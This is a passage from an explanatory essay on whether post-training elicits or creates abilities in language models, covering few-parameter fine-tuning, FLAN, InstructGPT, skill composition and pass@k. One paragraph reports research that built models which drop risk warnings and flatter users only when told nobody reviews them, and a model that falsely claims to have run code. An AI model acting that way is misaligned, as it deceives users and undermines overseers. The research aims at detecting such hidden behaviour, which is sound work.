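Developers can also limit the information directly by training very few of a model's parameters. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it. As the number of trained parameters grows, the share of the gap closed follows an S-shaped logistic curve across several kinds of task and families of model. These parameter counts are also upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might close as much of the gap with fewer.

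At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, so a gain stored in them can't include much new knowledge. But even in the best cases, that gain closes only half of the gap, and new knowledge would most likely show up in the other half.

The most extreme result comes from reinforcement learning, which Donoway and colleagues' analysis of EDL doesn't cover. There the model learns from its own attempts, so there is no fixed list of labels whose encoding lengths can be added up. Task complexity still applies, because the length of a finished program doesn't depend on how it was produced.

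Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter until it had almost nothing left to train. Their update to a weight matrix W is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, the Ps are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Different parts of the model can share the same numbers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

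Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model has to learn under each method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every detail of a worked solution, including the many that don't affect whether it is right, such as the choice of words. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is entirely about correctness. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, the rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 numbers could store only 208 bits.

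*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against equating reinforcement learning with eliciting capabilities and supervised fine-tuning with creating them. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced by itself, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do this. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model already does, particularly when the developer penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, but in principle it can do more.

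Much of the 15-point gain may come from how the test was set up. In a second set of experiments, which took its baseline from another team's evaluation, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% with 13 parameters. The results on harder tests are more impressive. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters (208 bits) raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so the result shows little about what its base model could do. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models at every size, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

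### How many parameters would a novice need?

Success with few trainable parameters is evidence of elicitation only if a model without the ability would need more. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a tiny pretrained language model learned to classify sentences by sentiment with about 0.5% as many trainable parameters as there were weights in the part being trained. Small networks that started from random weights needed 14–32% on other tasks. The paper warns that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, tasks and standards of success all differed.

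In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran controlled comparisons, though of behaviours rather than abilities. They built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its responses. One left out obvious risks, and another flattered users by ignoring flaws in their reasoning. Each had a control version that never misbehaved. Using ten prompting attacks, the researchers couldn't tell the misbehaving models from their controls. They then trained both members of each pair on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, updating only a random fraction of the parameters.

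With too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. In between, usually at 3–10%, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it much more readily than its control. The children's-story experiment showed the same pattern when the number of training steps varied instead. The amount of training has to be large enough to reveal an existing behaviour but too small to create a new one, and researchers can find that range only by testing a model that they know lacks the behaviour.

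The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. All of these models could presumably write an angry reply or a false claim before training, so the experiment measured how readily they would do so. Nobody has yet tested whether the method would also separate a model that can do mathematics from one that can't.

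### When a few bits are new

Even a perfect count of bits would disagree with data novelty in some cases. One is the model that calculates sales tax correctly but has never seen the new rate. If it assigns equal probability to 100 rates, identifying the right one takes about 6.6 bits. That is a tiny amount of information by any of these measures, but the model didn't have it. It seems best to say that the training created the knowledge of the rate and that nearly all of the ability to work out bills was already there. A count of bits can show how much was missing, which is often more useful than classifying the whole ability as revealed or created.

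Minerva raises the opposite problem. The largest version trained on 26 billion tokens, and if its weights absorbed only a hundredth of a bit from each, the total would be 260 million bits. That total wouldn't show whether training created a capability, because it would include everything that helps a model predict mathematical web pages and papers, even the style of physics abstracts and the format of references. The part that helps with competition problems might be large or very small. Searching for the shortest program that takes PaLM from 8.8% to 33.6% on MATH could narrow the estimate, but outsiders can't try this because Google never released PaLM's weights.

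## Whether the gain carries over to other tasks: the case of instruction tuning

Counting bits requires a model's weights or its training data. It is much easier to check whether a gain transfers to tasks that the fine-tuning data didn't include, but people draw opposite conclusions when it does.

### Two opposite readings

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to summarise news articles, and it also gets better at answering questions about contracts. One argument says that the ability was latent:

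1. The fine-tuning data contained no questions about contracts.
2. Training can't teach a model to do a task that the data doesn't include.
3. Therefore, the model could already answer such questions, and fine-tuning revealed the ability.

The opposite argument, which starts from the lookup table, is that a gain is a real new ability only if it carries over to other tasks. On this view, the improvement on contracts is evidence that fine-tuning created an ability, and a gain limited to the training articles would have been memorisation.

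The two arguments differ at premise 2. The premise is roughly true of facts, since a model can't learn who signed a particular lease from any number of news summaries, but it is false of methods. A child who learns long multiplication from fifty worked examples can then multiply numbers that appear in none of them, and nobody concludes that the child could already multiply. Fine-tuning shows that an ability was latent only if the data contains neither the test task nor any method the task needs.

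The second argument also has a gap. Transfer shows that a gain is more than memorisation, but this is true whether fine-tuning created the ability or revealed it. For example, fine-tuning password-locked models on demonstrations from one area of MATH also unlocked their ability in the other areas, which they had before the fine-tuning.

The two readings make different predictions. If fine-tuning reveals an ability, many kinds of training data should produce the gain, a better prompt should produce much of it, and the gain should be small on tasks the model already attempted. If fine-tuning creates the ability, the gain should depend on whether the data contains the relevant method, and it should extend to problems the base model couldn't solve with any prompt.

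### FLAN

Instruction tuning is a good test case because it is meant to improve models on tasks they haven't trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started with LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by task type, such as translation or reading comprehension. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn its examples into instructions, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They called the tuned model FLAN.

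To test FLAN on one cluster of similar tasks, its developers trained a version of it on the other clusters. For example, they trained the version they tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) without any inference datasets. They also left out the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are similar. Earlier researchers had often held out only individual datasets, so they could train a model on one inference dataset and test it on another.

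FLAN's fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. LaMDA-PT's pretraining data contained 2.49 trillion tokens. If the model went through that data once, fine-tuning used about 0.01% as much compute as pretraining.

FLAN did better than LaMDA-PT on most of the held-out datasets. It also beat GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in the prompt. It beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets even when only GPT-3 had solved examples. These counts use whichever of FLAN's templates worked best on a separate set of examples, which slightly favors FLAN.

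Two other results fit elicitation well. On sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and some other tasks, FLAN without examples generally did about as well as or better than LaMDA-PT with a few examples in its prompt, so prompting could produce much of the gain. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of them written as unfinished sentences, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. A base model already completes sentences, so it doesn't need instructions for tasks in that form.

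Google later instruction-tuned PaLM to produce Flan-PaLM. The tuning used about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, which corresponds to about 1.6 billion tokens, far fewer than Minerva's fine-tuning used.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on requests mostly from OpenAI's customers. They first trained it on good responses that hired labelers wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The labelers then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became the reward for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

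Labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model is very unlikely to have had more knowledge or better reasoning ability than one over 100 times its size. More likely, GPT-3 often didn't do what the customer had asked even when it could. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Adding examples of following instructions to GPT-3's prompt reduced this to 71%, so a better prompt closed only part of the gap.

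InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very few examples of either. Ouyang and colleagues call this promising generalization, but they add that GPT-3 can do the same tasks with more careful prompting, as the first reading predicts. The training also lowered scores on some public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of French-to-English translation. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced these drops.

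By the criteria considered so far, instruction tuning looks like elicitation. It takes very little compute, most of its content is similar to text that is common in pretraining data, and it improves performance on many tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

### Why it may not be pure elicitation

Some of FLAN's held-out tasks were similar to its training tasks. For example, the model that Wei and colleagues tested on general-knowledge questions had been trained on reading comprehension, which also consists of answering questions. They also listed the possible answers in each classification prompt, so FLAN was trained to choose from a list in several task clusters. This training probably improves a model's performance on any multiple-choice test, including MMLU.

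Overlap is harder to avoid in larger collections of tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) points out that several datasets appear in both FLAN's collection and SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. The paper measures how close two tasks are by fine-tuning a model on each and checking how well it predicts the other task's answers. Researchers could use a measure like this to report how far a held-out task is from the training tasks, instead of relying on cluster names.

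The gains also had limits. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on FLAN's datasets and another only on their labelers' demonstrations. Labelers preferred the FLAN version to the demonstration-trained one 29.8% of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to it 73.4% of the time. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only 3.5% of their requests were for classification.

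The gain also depends on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of model. Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks for the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for the three with 8 billion or fewer. The small models may have had no latent abilities to reveal. Wei and colleagues suggest another explanation, that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. If so, tuning partly created the capability, since the large models learned something that the small ones couldn't.

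The 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT improved a great deal, which complicates both explanations. But its training and test prompts were the same kind of customer requests, only from different customers, so this was an easier test of transfer than FLAN's.

Training on more clusters kept improving FLAN's average score on the held-out tasks, with no sign of levelling off at seven clusters. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same inputs and answers without the instructions, FLAN did much worse on held-out tasks. So the gain carried over largely because FLAN had learned to read an instruction and act on it, which LaMDA-PT did badly. In the wrapper formula g(f(x)), instruction tuning seems to have built a small, general g that gave access to many old f's. It created, or at least greatly strengthened, the skill of following instructions, and mostly revealed the skills needed to carry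 them out.

### Can a model learn to combine skills?

Nobody outside Google and OpenAI can check what LaMDA-PT and GPT-3 were trained on, so researchers have turned to artificial tasks whose parts they control. They use these tasks to test whether training can give a model the ability to combine two skills it learned separately.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 generators of mathematics problems and used them to build three kinds of test: harder versions of the training problems, problems that need two skills the model practised only separately, and problems on which the practised method fails or becomes impractically long. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time.

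- **Harder problems:** On logic puzzles, the score rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.
- **Combined skills:** Training raised the score on a polygon problem from 13% by nearly 70 points, but most combinations of skills improved by about 6 points or less. Combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots didn't improve at all.
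- **New strategies:** Scores mostly stayed near zero.

Sun and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning overfits to patterns within each skill. This is the second reading of generalization, in which a gain that doesn't carry over to other tasks doesn't count as a flexible ability.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, think the trouble was the training data, which never rewarded combining anything. They taught 25 functions that change strings of letters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using meaningless names so that the model couldn't guess what the functions did. One deletes vowels and another collapses repeated letters, so applying both to "balloon" gives "bln". They then hid the definitions, trained the model further on some of the functions, and tested it on combinations of the others.

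| Further training | Score on two functions | Score on three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The last method also raised the score on four functions from 1% to about 15%. More surprisingly, the gain carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. In a model that had learned the basics of Countdown, reinforcement learning on single and combined string functions raised the score on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model that hadn't learned those basics failed completely.

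Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. The gain depended on what the training data contained, as would be expected if training created the skill. But before this training, more than half of Llama's wrong answers on three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function. That mistake disappeared after training. Llama had presumably read a lot of code with one function inside another, so it may already have been able to combine functions but rarely tried.

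Other experiments also suggest that practising combinations matters. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) found that fine-tuning on texts that combine some writing skills helps models combine others. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills doesn't reliably improve combined tasks, but training on combined tasks mostly preserves or improves the separate skills. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on unseen four-step chains by only 10 points, to 14.8%, while training on three-step chains helped much more.

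The pattern also appears in more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these instead of single problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 70.1% to 80.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The joined problems have an unusual form, so some of the gain may come from learning to read them. Transfer can also be uneven. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could build solutions with unfamiliar structures, but kept struggling with some structures no deeper than the ones they had mastered.

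### When researchers know what came before

How much a model gains from practising combinations of skills can depend on whether it has already seen some. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on demonstrations of arithmetic with disguised numbers, then used reinforcement learning on harder problems. Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model on problems with three to five parts when the demonstrations had included two-part problems, but brought no improvement when they had included only the separate skills.

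Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difference may arise because Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning with three-part problems, while Yuan and colleagues started with two functions. A model that had never practised two-part problems may almost never have solved three-part ones, leaving little to reward.

Another of their experiments looks much more like elicitation. Some models were trained on demonstrations of only one strategy, working either forwards from the start of a problem or backwards from its result. Others were trained on both but chose between them more or less at random. Reinforcement learning raised the score on harder problems from 47.0% to 95.7% for models with both strategies, mostly because they learned to choose the right one for each problem. Models trained only on the forward strategy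 barely improved, from 57.0% to 58.3%, and never learned the backward one.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further and controlled all of the pretraining by training a small model from scratch on chains of single steps that rewrite strings of letters. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then used reinforcement learning on problems that were often too long to solve one step at a time within the permitted length, and rewarded the model only for its final answer.

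The model produced valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", that were not among the steps in its pretraining data. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning created the capability, because the researchers know that the pretraining data didn't demonstrate the shortcuts.

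But models learned the shortcuts well only if their pretraining data often contained several shortening steps in a row. A comparison model pretrained on about as many shortening steps, but with fewer in a row, did much worse. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplied ingredients and reinforcement learning built procedures from them, which places the result between the two clear cases.

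Qwen3-4B developed similar shortcuts when it simplified logical circuits with disguised symbols. It even learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, a step that the fine-tuning had never demonstrated or required, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. The evidence that fine-tuning created the capability is weaker here, because Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly covered Boolean logic and the model may have applied a rule it had already learned.

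### Unseen by which training?

FLAN's held-out tasks were absent from its fine-tuning data, but they may have appeared in its pretraining data. They included RTE, an inference dataset from 2009, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019. Examples from either could have been on the web pages used to pretrain LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model. If they were, FLAN's gains on them may have come from tasks the base model had already been trained on.

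*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) looked for this problem in 12 models, using 16 classification datasets. On datasets older than their training data, models were more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On datasets with no apparent possibility of contamination, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. Separately fine-tuned models did about equally well on old and new datasets, which suggests that the new ones weren't harder.

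Li and Flanigan also compared successive versions of GPT-3. Between two of them, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. They take this as a sign that OpenAI's instruction tuning had helped with particular older datasets rather than with unfamiliar tasks in general.

A gain on held-out tasks rules out the possibility that the model merely memorised its fine-tuning examples. It can't show whether the model learned the whole ability in pretraining, learned only the parts then, or learned a new method in fine-tuning. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need either the pretraining data or a comparison model that certainly lacks the ability.

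A failure to transfer is ambiguous as well. In one of OMEGA's tests, Qwen solved 70% of a set of unusual matrix problems before any extra training. Reinforcement learning on standard matrix problems raised its score on the standard problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the unusual ones by 30 points. Someone who tested only the trained model could easily have underestimated what the original could do.

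## Whether the base model could already reach the answer by sampling

Giving the base model the same problem many times is a more direct way to find out what it could already do. Under the sampling criterion, fine-tuning elicits an ability if the base model already produces the correct answer within a stated number of tries, and creates one if it doesn't. Anyone who can run both models and check their answers can apply this test without knowing what either model was trained on.

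### The verdict depends on the number of tries

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent try. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, 256 tries succeed 92% of the time. If p is 0.01%, 256 tries succeed only 2.5% of the time, though 10,000 tries reach 63%. Training that raised p from 0.01% to 90% would therefore almost always count as creation if the limit were 256 tries, but would count as elicitation more often than not if it were 10,000. The limit k is a choice, as is the training budget b in the definition of a latent capability.

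A test's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its problems. To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With one correct answer among 256, the estimated pass@128 is 50%, because a random half of the answers has an even chance of including the correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures the change in a model's reach as its pass@256 after training minus its pass@256 before. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward.

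A model's pass@k is hard to predict from its ordinary score. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that both score 50% with one try. Model A has a 50% chance on every problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten tries, A reaches 99.9% and B is still at 50%. PaLM's 8.8% on MATH is ambiguous in the same way. If PaLM had an 8.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved 99% of the test with 50 tries, but if it could only ever solve the same 8.8%, more tries would have added nothing.

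A run of failures doesn't show that p is zero either. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that 256 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1.2%.

### What reweighting can and can't do

The test needs k because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability at every step, so it gives some probability to every possible text. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write any particular 100-token proof about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ tries. If any nonzero probability counted, that network could already prove every theorem with a short proof, which is the triviality argument again.

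In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu replace this strict notion with accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within limits on sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it only makes those behaviours more reliable, and creation if it adds to the set.

Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible outcome of such training is

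q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where p₀ is the base model's probability of giving answer y to question x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A probability of 1% then becomes 99.6%, and 0.01% becomes 69%. But one in a trillion becomes only about one in 45 million, so the model still practically never gives the answer.

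Real training often falls short of this, because it can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Cai and colleagues point out that if every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average and the problem has no effect on what the model learns from rewards. With 16 answers in a group and a p of 0.01%, only about one group in 625 contains a correct answer.

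In another way, the formula is too pessimistic, because it treats each question separately. A network uses the same weights for all questions, so practice on easy problems can raise its probability of solving hard ones it has never solved. This may have happened in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with letter strings.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already behaves as desired on most ordinary tries, and training makes it more consistent. Many changes of format and style are like this.
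- In tail reweighting, the right behaviour is rare but turns up with enough sampling, and training makes it common. The score can jump, which makes this kind of elicitation easy to mistake for creation.
- In barrier-crossing discovery, success requires a long run of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Training needs help from something like search, rewards for intermediate steps or feedback from tools. This is closer to creation.
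- In unsupported regimes, the base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so training needs new information or a different learning process.

Tail reweighting and barrier-crossing discovery differ by degree, and no particular value of p, the probability that the base model samples the answer, separates them. If an answer requires ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten, p is one in ten billion.

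Sampling settings can also give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Researchers often sample only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability at each step. The model then can't produce an answer that needs one of the excluded tokens, but changing the setting makes that answer possible again. A claim that a base model can't reach an answer therefore has to specify the sampling settings as well as k.

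### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that reinforcement learning would let language models discover new ways of reasoning, as it had let programs discover new strategies in Go. It compared base models with their trained versions at large values of k, the number of answers sampled per problem. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. They covered six tests, ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, with k up to 128 on most tests and 1,024 on the hardest.

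The trained models did better with one try. As the number of tries, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On undergraduate problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although most of the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

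More training widened the gap. These are the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models find correct answers more efficiently but gives them no fundamentally new reasoning.

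The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is strong. The second half is harder to establish, because a trained model could learn a new method for some problems while losing the ability to solve others. The paper's most direct evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning is that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but this was checked on only two AIME problems.

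Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar convergence with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its one-try score from 10.3% to 19.8%, but its 256-try score was almost unchanged, at 61.6% before training and 61.4% after.

They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain from training when each model had one try. At 256 tries, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, about 6 points more than either model alone, though its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model had apparently learned something useful that its own pass@256 didn't show, because training had also made its answers less varied. So a flat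 or falling pass@k doesn't prove that training added nothing.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers from that range at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Dragoi and colleagues show the effect of guessing on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model reached 100% on these with 8,192 tries. Guessing also favours the base model over the fine-tuned one, because the base model's answers are more varied.

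Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the problems that each model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, it had one for 5 of 6, not counting an ambiguous case. These samples are small, and the programming results are better evidence against the objection. It is nearly impossible for a program to pass a whole set of tests by luck, and the base models still overtook the trained ones.

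*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite result. It counts a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B trained with a method called DAPO beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had counted only final answers when they compared a DAPO-trained 32-billion-parameter model with its base model on the 2024 AIME, and they found that the base model did better. At least in mathematics, then, part of the base models' advantage at large k probably comes from correct answers with faulty reasoning.

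### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues didn't train for long enough or on the right problems. The best-known paper on this side is *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who report that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that large gains at high k mostly appear where the base model starts out solving very little, and they describe the *ProRL* findings as broadly consistent with theirs.

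After training on 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B-Base had a higher pass@1 (its score with one try) and a lower pass@1024 on most mathematics tests, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On one programming test, whether pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus code.

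Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting can produce gains like the BoxNet result, which looks like creation, without adding any new strategy. Suppose the base model uses the only strategy that works for a problem once in 10,000 tries, and training on other problems raises that to once in 20. Pass@256 on that problem rises from 2.5% to almost 100%, although training has only made an existing strategy more common. Under the sampling criterion, this is creation at k = 256 and usually elicitation at k = 10,000.

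They also looked directly for new strategies, using a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by method. Of the trained model's solutions, 12.7% used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the methods were new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. The trained model used fewer methods per question than the base model, averaging 2.7 compared with 3.2.

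*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a much larger, trillion-parameter base model through reinforcement learning. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes the early phase both as expanding the model's reasoning boundary and as unlocking abilities that had been dormant since pretraining. By the sampling criterion with k = 1,024, that phase counts as creating capabilities. The paper calls them dormant in the looser sense that pretraining had supplied the necessary knowledge.

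### Solutions from a stronger model

The clearest cases of fine-tuning extending what a model can solve involve outside help. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled version scored well above the original at every k tested. They take this to mean that distillation, unlike their reinforcement learning, introduced new patterns of reasoning.

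Distillation is ordinary supervised training, and Li and Liu argue that its effect depends on where the examples came from. If a developer samples the base model many times and trains it on its few correct answers, the result is tail reweighting, which makes answers the model could already produce more likely. Training on a stronger model's answers instead can add behaviour that the base model could not reach by sampling.

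Cai and colleagues used a curriculum method that combines distillation with reinforcement learning. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find training problems that it solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

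They also report that 226 of the 538 problems the models had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable. Some of these must be luck, since a model would solve a few more on a second run even without further training. But luck should also cause about as many solved problems to become unsolved, and their totals imply that only 38 did. These counts are less reliable than the averages, because the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for one model while its scores imply 53.

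The low starting score is a more serious reason for doubt. Before training, their Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 in one try, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the difference is so large that the prompt or the limit on answer length may have lowered the first score. If so, some of the problems that became solvable after training were probably solvable before it, with a better prompt or a higher limit. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also raised this model's pass@256 on all three tests, and raised it more than the curriculum did on two of them.

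Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry solutions that GPT-5 had written and Olmo had rewritten in its own words. To produce each rewrite, their software repeatedly cut a draft at a random point and had Olmo continue it with GPT-5's solution in view. The software tended to keep the new draft if Olmo, unaided, was more likely to write it than the previous one. After fine-tuning, the model's pass@k stayed above the original's up to the largest k they tried. On some problems that the original had never solved, the fine-tuned model succeeded on as many as 67.2% of its tries.

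This is good evidence of creation at the values of k tested, but the multiple-choice chemistry questions complicate it. Random guessing among four options would almost never fail 50 times in a row, so a model that misses such a question on every try is probably repeating a fixed mistake. Correcting a mistake may take far less training than teaching a skill.

In the curriculum experiment, the sampling criterion also conflicts with the amount of information the models received. Each model saw 60 to 103 worked solutions, which is within the range that unlocked password-locked models. That number would suggest elicitation, but the pass@256 results suggest creation. They could both be right if the models already had nearly all the skills they needed and the teacher showed them a combination they would almost never have tried.

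### A right answer that nobody can pick out

One right answer among 10,000 doesn't help a person who can't tell which one it is. Majority voting, which Minerva relied on, helps only when the right answer is the most common one. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the base model's 16 answers included a correct one for 30% of the AIME problems, but voting among them picked the correct answer for only 16.7%. The trained model was right 19.3% of the time with a single try, so someone without the answer key would do better with one answer from the trained model than with a vote among 16 from the base model.

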